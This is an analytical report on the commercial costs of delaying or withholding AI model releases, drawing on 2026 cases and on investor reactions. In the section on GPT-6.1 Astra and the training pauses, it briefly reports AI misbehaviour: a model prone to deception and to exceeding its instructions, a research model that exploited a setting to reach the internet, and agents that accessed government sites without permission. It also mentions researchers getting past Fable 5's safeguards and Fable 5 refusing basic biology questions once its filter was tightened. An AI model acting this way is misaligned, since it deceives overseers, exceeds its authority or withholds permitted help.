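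Web visits are a poor measure of what OpenAI lost among businesses, because businesses mostly reach its models through their own software. They are also the customers most likely to have wanted GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. A delay could lose OpenAI a large contract while hardly affecting ChatGPT's traffic.

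## How readily users and businesses change models

While OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers could wait, keep using an older model or try one of Anthropic's new ones. The cost of such a delay depends on how easily customers switch to a rival and back.

### Why easy switching both helps and hurts

Easy switching lets a late developer win back the customers it loses, while reluctance to switch protects the ones it already has.

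Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 1,000 business customers who each pay $1,000 a week, and that a rival launches a better model just as a four-week delay begins. During the delay, 200 companies that would have chosen the delayed model buy the rival's instead. If switching is easy, 300 existing customers also leave, but all 500 companies switch to the delayed model once it is out, so the developer loses at most $2 million in revenue. If switching is hard, no existing customers leave, but the 200 new companies stay with the rival for a year, which costs the developer $10.4 million.

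With 20 new companies instead of 200, the losses would be about $1.3 million and $1.0 million. So customers' reluctance to switch makes a delay expensive mainly when many buyers are choosing for the first time.

The AI market has recently had many such buyers. OpenRouter is a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Its weekly traffic tripled between August 2025 and February 2026, growing about 19% every four weeks, according to Lisk's *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), a student paper from New York University. But growth among American businesses has slowed. AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65% in October 2026, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Lisk counts tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and Ramp counts dollars, so falling prices may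 explain part of the difference.

### What happens when a new model comes out

In a 2025 paper, Fradkin, an economist at Boston University and Amazon, found that new models on OpenRouter gain users quickly, then level off within weeks. Some took users from existing models, while others mainly brought in new use.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, a cloud service through which businesses rent models. For successful launches on OpenRouter, they compared daily use of the new model with that of the five most popular existing models, from about 20 days before the launch to 20 days after. On Azure, they tracked the share of firms using each older model.

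| New model | Data | What happened to other models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Azure | The two most popular existing models quickly lost many of their customers |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | OpenRouter | Total use grew, with little sign of switching |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | OpenRouter | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much use as the new model gained, and rivals barely changed |
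| Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025) | OpenRouter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as much use as the new model gained, but stayed popular |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | OpenRouter | It won a very large share within a week, while other leading models kept to their earlier trends |

Claude users mostly moved from one Claude model to the next. If Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet four weeks late, most of them would probably have kept using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Demirer and colleagues also found that closed models, which only their developers can license, usually launch at about the same price as their predecessors, so Anthropic would then have lost little revenue from those users.

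The launches also suggest that a developer doesn't lose many existing customers in the first three weeks after a rival's release. However, use was growing so fast that a launch could slow the growth of competing models without causing a visible fall in their use. After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped growing. Demirer and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't tell what would have happened without each launch.

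Customers moved between developers a great deal over several months. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's traffic peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's rose to just above 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took share from both after late August. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025, which together had about 60% of all traffic, had existed in February. A developer that fell behind for six months would probably lose many of these customers, but a delay of three or four weeks gives them much less time to leave.

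xAI also paid for some of its success. It subsidised Grok Code Fast 1, which programmers could use free in the coding app Roo Code. A rival could do the same during another developer's delay.

Lisk's results suggest that a customer who gives up waiting for OpenAI would be more likely to choose Anthropic or Google than an open Chinese model. He put closed models in one group and open-weight models in another, and estimated that when one product's price rises by 10%, use of each other leading product in its group rises by about 1.3%, compared with less than 0.1% in the other group. The estimate is for price changes rather than late launches, and Lisk's data end in February 2026, before the surge in American use of Chinese models that Axios reported that June.

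### The users who arrive first

*State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens, grouped users by the month they started using a model and measured how many were still using it later. Most soon left. But about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it five months later, a far higher share than in later groups. For GPT-4o mini, only the group from its launch month stayed, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, no group did.

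The study's explanation is that some users have a job that no existing model can do. They build their software around the first model that can do it, and then have little reason to look for another. The study calls this the "glass slipper" effect.

If this is right, a delay is most dangerous to a developer when its model has a valuable new ability and a rival is about to release one with the same ability, because whoever launches first gets the users who stay.

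Another possible explanation is that people who try a model in its first month are keener or have more work for it, and would have stayed just as long if it had come out a month later. The study can't separate the two explanations. Employees of OpenRouter and one of its investors wrote it, both of which benefit from interest in comparing models.

The study also understates loyalty to developers because it measures loyalty to individual models. Someone who moves from Claude 4 Sonnet to a newer Claude counts as having left, although Anthropic still gets the money.

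Some users return to a model after leaving it. Among those who started with DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, the share using it rose again around the third month. *State of AI* suggests the returning users had tried other models and found DeepSeek's better for their work.

### Using several models at once

OpenRouter's customers probably change models more readily than most businesses do, because they chose a service built for switching. They can change models without a new account or contract, and they can set a second model to take over automatically if the first fails.

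Most applications on OpenRouter use one model at a time. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which has OpenRouter data up to April 2026, found that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month.

Azure's customers behaved similarly. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms using several models in the same month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, according to Demirer and colleagues. But most of these firms used one model for more than 90% of their work, which suggests they were mainly experimenting with the others.

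The Azure figures are a rough guide to how many suppliers a firm has. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm using two of them might have had only one supplier. A firm that used GPT-4o through Azure and bought Claude directly from Anthropic would have appeared in the figures as using only one model.

Even an application that uses only one model can switch, for example by sending its requests to Gemini instead of Claude. Switching is easier for a company that already uses models from more than one developer, known as multi-homing, because it has already tested the second model and set up the account. Multi-homing should therefore make customers quicker to leave a developer whose model is late, and quicker to return.

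### Consumers and habit

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025 for *Beyond Benchmarks* and received 388 responses. Among 170 active users who gave complete answers about the chatbots they used, 82.4% had used at least two in the past six months and 52.9% at least three. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from a sample recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, in which about 80% of respondents used chatbots daily or almost daily. Trying Gemini once in six months also doesn't mean that somebody has stopped using ChatGPT.

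The same survey has some evidence of habit. About 72% of ChatGPT's users had started with it, and they rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.82 among those who had started with another chatbot. Awan and colleagues suggest that people become attached to the first chatbot they use. But people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have left, which would raise the average among those who remained.

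They also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 20% would switch to a competitor, and the rest would choose a cheaper plan or stop using AI tools. A four-week wait for a new model is presumably less annoying than a 25% price rise, so probably fewer than 20% would leave during a delay, even among enthusiasts.

Web traffic also suggests that people add chatbots more often than they replace them, because ChatGPT's visits hardly fell while Gemini and Claude grew.

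Stored memory could make it harder for users to switch chatbots. If a chatbot has stored details about a user's job, family and writing style, the user would have to explain them again to a new one. Claude now has memory, scheduled tasks, and projects that keep files and instructions together, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors. In the 2025 survey, 19 of 159 answers to a question about the feature people most wanted mentioned long-term memory. That shows some demand for memory, but there is little evidence on how many people stay with a chatbot because of it.

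Default apps, such as Gemini on Google's phones, probably matter more over years than over weeks, because an OpenAI user who sees the Gemini button during a delay has probably seen it many times before.

### Businesses, contracts and approval

Ramp has some of the best regular data on which AI companies businesses pay. Its index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as using AI if it paid for an AI product that month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). In May 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by 41% to 39%, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). By August, OpenAI was gaining but still trailed. Begeek concludes that companies switch easily as performance, prices and data requirements change.

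The data don't quite prove that companies switched from Anthropic to OpenAI, because OpenAI could have gained new customers without any company leaving Anthropic. Customer counts can also miss switching, since a company that moves 90% of its work from one supplier to the other but keeps a small subscription with the first still counts as a customer of both.

Analysts relied on spending data partly because neither company published its accounts, as Kitson (2026) points out in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*. Anthropic made its accounts public on October 26, when it publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company needs to sell shares to the public.

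According to Sacra's summary of the filing and its first amendment, 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 depended on how much customers used its models, and subscriptions brought in the other 21%. At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet recorded as sales, which was less than 11 weeks of sales at the third quarter's rate. Accounting rules allow companies to leave some short contracts out of this figure, but many customers could apparently reduce their spending quickly without breaking a contract.

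Few customers seem to have changed models. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. But many could still have left. If customers responsible for a third of the earlier spending had gone, the rest would have had to spend 13.5 times as much as before to produce the same figure. The figure also covers a full year, so it can't show what customers do during a four-week delay.

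Sacra writes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which is better at a task. If a developer delays a model, these companies might leave within days, but they would have little trouble coming back.

Security approval slows switching at other companies. Before a bank can send client data to a new AI supplier, it may have to examine the supplier's security and agree on how the supplier will handle the data. If that takes six weeks, the bank can't complete a switch during a four-week delay. But Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a company that already buys cloud services from one of them may need much less time.

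### Whether integration outlasts a technical lead

Some analysts think that a company's best protection is to make its products part of its customers' daily work. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, writes that leads on benchmarks, the standard tests of models' abilities, have a half-life of six to 12 months, "but switching costs do not". Rolfes works for PitchBook, which sells research to investors. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which customers have connected to their systems for testing and releasing software. He argues that they wouldn't remove it just because another company had a better model.

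If half of a lead disappears in six to 12 months, a four-week delay uses up only about 5 to 10% of it. A developer that is well ahead would then lose fairly little from a short delay, even without any switching costs. But Rolfes doesn't explain where the six-to-12-month figure comes from.

He writes for investors who want to know whether Anthropic is worth its price, and customer loyalty is part of the case for a high price. He acknowledges that his rating of Anthropic's competitive position assumes it is keeping its customers. In an interview for *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, published by PitchBook's parent company, Morningstar, he described such deep integration as a hurdle Anthropic still had to clear.

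The S-1 partly supports him. Anthropic reported net revenue retention far above the 140% to 170% that Rolfes had estimated in June. But Anthropic had some of the best models that year, so customers may have stayed for the quality. A better test would be how many stay after Anthropic's models have been worse than competitors' for several months.

Some customers have already switched providers despite integrating a model into their products. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product that competed with its own. Spellbook had an unusual reason to leave, but its case shows that a company can replace much of a model's work even when its own product depends on that model.

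The makers of coding tools can also change the model without their users changing anything else. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A programmer who is used to Cursor may be loyal to Cursor and barely notice whose model it uses. Rolfes' argument is more convincing for Claude Code, because Anthropic owns both the tool and the model.

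Changing models may become harder as companies give AI more complicated work. The consultancy Fideres argues in *The AI boom is following a familiar script* that switching costs will grow as businesses build workflows, skills and agents around a single model. If this forecast is right, developers will find it easier to keep existing customers during a delay, but harder to win over new customers who chose a competitor in the meantime.

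### Who leaves in four weeks and who returns

Most consumers who regularly use one chatbot would probably stay through a four-week delay, and many wouldn't know about it. Enthusiasts would try a rival's new model, but many already use several chatbots and could easily return. People choosing their first chatbot are harder to win back if they pick a rival's, but the developer's older model is still available to them, and few are likely to choose based on the latest release.

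Software developers who pay per use and can easily change models are the most likely to leave within days. Most should return if the delayed model is better or cheaper for their task. The main exceptions are developers who needed a new capability and got it from a rival first. If they behave like the early users of Claude 4 Sonnet, about 40% could still be using the rival's model five months later.

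Companies that have built a model into their software have little reason to remove it during a four-week delay. A delay, unlike Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, doesn't take away anything they already use. Companies with a second supplier may send it some new work, but they can move that work back fairly easily if they haven't built much around that supplier's model.

The most serious losses are likely to be companies that choose a supplier for a large project during those four weeks. Once they have trained staff, passed security checks and built agents around a rival's model, they may not reconsider for a year or more. There may be only a few such companies, but a few customers can account for a large share of a developer's revenue. Anthropic's five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If the risks allow it, a developer could try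 to keep such a customer by giving it supervised access to the delayed model before the public launch.

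## What happened when finished models were held back

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each restricted, withdrew or shelved new models. Neither company visibly lost its place in the market afterwards, probably because each was selling other good models.

| Model | What happened | When | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI tested it before launch | About six months, to March 2023 | OpenAI |
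| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic gave it only to partners | From April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic switched it off three days after launch | June 12 to July 1, 2026 | US government |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI offered it only to approved customers | June 26, 2026 to some time in July | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved it before a planned October launch | Reported September 28, 2026 | OpenAI |

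OpenAI also paused some of its training in the summer and autumn of 2026. A training pause delays unfinished models, so customers notice it later or not at all.

### GPT-4's six months of testing

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, after spending six months looking for dangerous behaviour and training the model to avoid it. At the launch, OpenAI said that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. So OpenAI also used some of that time to make a product that ordinary customers would prefer.

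The wait gave rivals little opportunity. Google and Anthropic did not open their own chatbots to the public until the month GPT-4 came out. During the wait, ChatGPT grew quickly on GPT-3.5, and Microsoft had GPT-4 running in its Bing chatbot about five weeks before the model's official launch.

GPT-4 then stayed at or near the front for about a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. If GPT-4 had come out six months sooner and lost its lead on the same date, it would have led for 18 months instead of 12. On that assumption, testing took up a third of the time OpenAI could have sold it as a leading model.

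Delaying GPT-4 probably lost OpenAI much less than a third of the model's revenue. The missing months would have come when hardly anyone paid for a chatbot, since OpenAI only began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in February 2023. Dean Ball's claim that a model earns much of its money soon after release doesn't fit a market that is just beginning. But an earlier GPT-4 might have started the chatbot boom by itself, giving OpenAI several more months of it.

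The delay was probably less than six months, since OpenAI would have needed some of that time to prepare a launch anyway.

A developer that repeated this today could not expect the same result. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. If it had finished GPT-5.5 in April and then tested it for six months, the model would have gone on sale in October, already behind two newer models.

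### Mythos Preview, a model for partners only

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected government and technology partners. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, it gave the model to companies that maintain critical infrastructure so they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations by early June.

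Everyone else waited about two months for a comparable model. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic put Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, on general sale. It limited Mythos 5, which has fewer, to trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

During those two months, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in valuation and, by Ramp's count, in business customers, even though OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same period. Anthropic might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale, so this doesn't prove that the restriction cost it little. But a company can evidently keep its best model from most customers for two months and still gain on its main rival, if its other models are good enough.

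The partners also included some of Anthropic's most demanding customers, who could therefore keep working with its newest model. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that many of the partners were using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and to learn what frontier models could do in security.

Safety work had other costs besides the wait. In the month before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a change that "carries real costs for us with customers". The release date doesn't affect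 this cost, since a bank that objects to having its data stored will still object a year after the launch.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 12, when Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale.

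The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic considers the finding minor because weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which is not a neutral party, also says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre tried the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

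A few more days of testing would therefore probably not have saved the launch. Before June 9, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had already spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had also said publicly that people would probably find narrow ways round the safeguards. If it had discovered Amazon's technique during a longer test, it might well have judged the technique harmless and launched anyway.

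Anthropic could hardly have foreseen the order either. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had apparently never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled export. The department had also indicated in three published opinions that remote access to cloud software is not an export.

Many customers took Anthropic's side. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government. Customers' anger at officials probably limited the damage to Anthropic's reputation. But a business that had just planned a project around Fable 5 learned that it could lose the model overnight, which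 is a good reason to keep a second supplier.

Customers who needed a replacement could use Claude Opus 4.8 or a rival's model such as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5.6, was available only to approved customers from June 26. Chinese developers faced no such restrictions. Shortly before Fable 5 returned, a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back*.

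The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day. Cloud customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got it back soon after. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming and passes them to Opus 4.8. Some users soon complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology.

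Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until July 7 and to charge for each use after that, but it later extended the date to July 12. Such a short extension suggests that Anthropic had not lost a large share of its customers, though a shortage of servers could also explain it.

Claude's share of web visits still rose between April and July, so the suspension didn't stop its growth among consumers. The monthly figures are too coarse to show how many visits it lost in June.

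Fable 5 was available for about three of its first 22 days. Without the order, it would have been on the market for at least three weeks before GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

### The executive order and GPT-5.6

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on June 2, after political infighting delayed it for weeks. The order told federal agencies to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before their broader release, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

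Like any other test, a preview delays the launch only if the model is otherwise ready before the preview ends, or if officials find a fault that takes time to fix.

The agencies hadn't yet built the framework when OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, so the government improvised. Two White House offices asked the company to start with a small group of partners. A source told Axios they asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On June 26, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to customers whose names it had shared with the government. The restriction covered the flagship, Sol, and its cheaper versions, Terra and Luna.

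The government was more cautious than OpenAI's own rules required. In OpenAI's tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol had found the beginnings of an attack but hadn't produced one that worked, so the company concluded that Sol fell below its highest category of cyber risk.

The time OpenAI lost is hard to estimate. The company had already used 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against its own safeguards, and it planned two more weeks of testing by people before the general launch. Sam Altman told employees he hoped for a wide release a "couple of weeks" after the limited one, and all three models went on general sale in July. The request may have added almost nothing to the wait if OpenAI would have run those tests anyway, but the whole period counts as a delay if OpenAI scheduled them only because it had to wait.

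OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the preview as government-mandated. The company agreed to the request two weeks after officials forced its main rival's best model off the market, so it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime".

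A delay under this kind of pressure differs from one a company chooses after seeing its own test results. OpenAI couldn't decide by itself when the restriction would end, and it had no published standard to meet. But it could tell customers that a general release was only weeks away, which Anthropic couldn't do in June.

The Fable 5 suspension also led Anthropic to promise the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for the tests. If this early access delays later models, the suspension will have set Anthropic back by more than the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable.

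There is no sign that the limited release hurt OpenAI much. ChatGPT's share of web visits was slightly higher in July than in May, and by August OpenAI was catching up with Anthropic among Ramp's business customers. But OpenAI's main competitor had just lost and regained its best model, which may have helped OpenAI more than the restriction hurt it.

### Two pauses in training

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then resumed this work in stages. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold on that date.

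OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either. It did estimate that its new monitoring system, which watches models for signs of unauthorised behaviour, needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

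OpenAI's pause affected Astra, a model that was close to release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on the model but still intended to release it. The launch slipped by about two weeks if reinforcement learning was the slowest remaining job, and by less otherwise. Only OpenAI was delayed, because Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

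OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September after a two-week wait. The wait evidently did not deter customers, who used the model so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

The shortage of computing power probably made the delay cheaper. When a developer has more demand than its servers can handle, it can use the same servers in the meantime to sell more of its older models.

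The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal research model exploited a faulty setting and gained limited internet access. It resumed training and internal use after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

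OpenAI launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, during the first week of this pause in its most advanced research. Both had presumably finished training already. Any commercial loss from the 11-day pause would come from the delay of a later model, and OpenAI might still make up the time. The pause also kept employees from using the most advanced models in their work, which may have slowed other projects.

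### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI cancelled it because of faults closely related to this strength. Saachi Jain of OpenAI said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

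Of the 2026 cases, this is the closest to the decision a developer faces after ordinary pre-release testing. OpenAI chose to wait because of its own results, before any customer had the model and without a government order. Its rivals were free to carry on.

News reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model (Beaumont) or cancelled it (Gangwar). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in its place on November 17. A cancelled model earns nothing, so the work that went into it is lost unless the developer can reuse it. OpenAI probably reused much of its work on the withheld model in GPT-6.2 Astra, but outsiders don't know how much.

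OpenAI was in a good position to wait. GPT-6 Astra was a few weeks old, Sol and Luna were newer, and GPT-6.1 Terra followed on October 26, so customers had several recent OpenAI models to choose from that month. Although Anthropic released three models around the same time, October traffic figures suggest that ChatGPT lost at most about 2% of its visits. Losses among business customers could be larger, but fourth-quarter revenue figures won't be available until 2027.

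GPT-6.2 Astra put OpenAI back near the front. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked it among the top models in November. A developer can therefore skip a release and still be competitive about seven weeks later. This supports Aaron Levie's description of the industry as a game of leapfrog, at least in model quality. But a company that signed a large contract with Anthropic in October would not necessarily cancel it because OpenAI ranked well in November.

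The delay may have helped OpenAI's reputation. Jackson wrote that OpenAI deserved credit for it, though he objected to leaving such decisions to a private company. The timing probably helped too, because launching a model known to deceive people and exceed its instructions would have been unusually risky that week. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission, and it announced the delay the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House.

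### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion. That was slow for the company, and the suspension of Fable 5 is a plausible but unproven cause.

Almost all of the suspension fell in June, in the second quarter, and Fable 5 returned on the first day of the third. Sales lost in June would therefore have lowered second-quarter revenue and made third-quarter growth look faster. The figures imply second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. As a hypothetical example, if the suspension had reduced Anthropic's revenue by $500 million, second-quarter revenue without it would have been $12.1 billion, and third-quarter growth would have been 39% instead of 45%.

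The suspension could still have hurt the third quarter if customers left in June and didn't return. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other explanations: many people disliked Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 models, customers objected to the 30-day storage of their data, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Some people also claim that customers use less AI in the summer. Astra can explain only part of the slowdown because it came out in September, the last month of the quarter. GPT-5.6 was available for much longer.

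Storing data and using the stricter filter are costs of making Fable 5 safer, not of releasing it late. An outsider who sees only the revenue can't separate their effects from those of the suspension.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't solve the problem, because a sale that moves from one to the other counts twice in the gap between them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two developers would each have grown from 100 to 110 in sales, but a delay at the first moves 5 of its sales to the second. They finish at 105 and 115, a gap of 10, although the first developer lost only 5.

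The error goes the other way if both developers are held back. If each loses 3 because customers put off buying, both finish at 107 and the comparison shows no loss. Something like this happened in the last days of June. Fable 5 was off the market and GPT-5.6 was available only to approved customers (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), so neither company could take full advantage of the other's restrictions.

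Developers also bias the evidence by choosing which models to delay. OpenAI could hold back GPT-4 because ChatGPT was growing without it, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while it was selling three other new models. Companies are probably more willing to hold back a model when they can afford to. If so, the voluntary delays that outsiders can study cost less than the ones companies decided against would have.

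The suspension of Fable 5 doesn't have this bias, because the government chose the date. The two weeks from June 12, before OpenAI's limited launch, offer the best chance to measure what happens when one developer loses its newest model and its main rival carries on. A payments company or cloud provider with daily records could compare customers who had started using Fable 5 in its first three days with similar customers who hadn't, and see which group spent more with OpenAI afterwards. That would still measure the effect of taking a model away, which probably annoys customers more than delaying one they have never used.

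## How investors react to rushed, late and withheld releases

When a listed company announces that a product will be late, investors usually reprice its shares the same day, long before sales figures show the delay's effect. OpenAI has no listed shares and Anthropic had none until November 2026, so most of the evidence comes from Google and from companies outside AI.

### How an event study works

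An event study estimates how much of a change in a share price came from one piece of news. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2007), in *Intra-Industry Effects of Delayed New Product Introductions*, used a standard version. They began by measuring how each company's shares normally moved with the stock market, using prices from 200 to 60 days before the announcement. For the days around the announcement, they then calculated

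abnormal return = actual return − (α + β · market return).

α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share responds to the market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0 and β is 1.2, and that a company announces a delay on a day when the market falls by 1%. The formula predicts a fall of 1.2%. If the shares fall by 4%, the abnormal return is −2.8%.

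The measured share-price reaction to an announcement also includes the effect of any other news about the company that day. Researchers therefore average the reactions to many announcements, so that unrelated good and bad news roughly cancels out. A study of a single event can't do this.

A company's market value is its share price times its number of shares. When it falls, shareholders are poorer on paper, but the fall does not by itself reduce the company's cash or number of customers. It does hurt the company if it needs to sell new shares, or if it pays its staff partly in shares and has to offer more of them.

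The fall in a company's value is closer to a forecast of lower profits. At a discount rate of 10%, the value drops by $100 billion if investors come to expect $10 billion less profit every year from then on. Investors can easily be wrong. Michigan State University's *Stock market fails to predict product performance* (2017) describes research on 208 vehicles that carmakers announced in advance between 2001 and 2014. Investors' first reactions correctly predicted how a vehicle would do in only 48% to 55% of cases, about as often as a coin toss would.

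### Bard's first week

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. In a Twitter advertisement, a user asked Bard which James Webb Space Telescope discoveries to tell a nine-year-old about, according to Olson's *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (2023). Bard's answer suggested that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. But the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took the first one in 2004, according to IOL's *Google’s parent company loses more than $100 billion* (2023).

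On Tuesday, Microsoft announced that it would build ChatGPT into its Bing search engine and office software. Its shares rose 3%, according to The Conversation. On Wednesday, Reuters pointed out Bard's mistake, and Google held an event that "failed to dazzle", according to a Reuters report reprinted in Legal Insurrection's *Google Loses $100 Billion in Market Value after Chatbot Incorrectly Answers Question*.

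Alphabet's shares closed that day at $99.37, down 7.7% from $107.64, and the company's market value fell by more than $100 billion. Many reports put the fall at 9%, which was roughly the largest drop during the day. Both figures include any movement explained by the wider market, which an event study would subtract. By mid-May, the shares were trading above $107.64 again, though by then investors had also seen another quarter's results and newer AI products from Google.

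*A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) linked the fall in Google's share price to the mistake in its chatbot advertisement. If that is right, investors punished Google for showing an unready product, and a few more days of checking would have been well worthwhile. Reuters also mentioned worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. If those caused the fall, investors punished Google for being late, and it should have released a chatbot sooner.

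The timing suggests the mistake mattered. Alphabet's shares rose on Tuesday, when Microsoft presented its new Bing, and fell only on Wednesday. But Google also held its own event on Wednesday, and investors may have waited to see how it would answer Microsoft.

Records of individual trades could help separate the two explanations. Alphabet's shares opened on Wednesday at $102.05, so about two-thirds of the day's fall had happened before regular trading began. A researcher could compare minute-by-minute prices with the times when Reuters published its story and Google's event started. Analysts' forecasts of Google's search revenue for years ahead would also be useful, since analysts should have cut them if investors feared for the search business, but left them almost unchanged if the problem was an embarrassing advertisement.

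Both explanations may be partly right. On its own, a wrong answer about a telescope does little harm to a search business, but investors who already suspected Google was behind could take it as confirmation.

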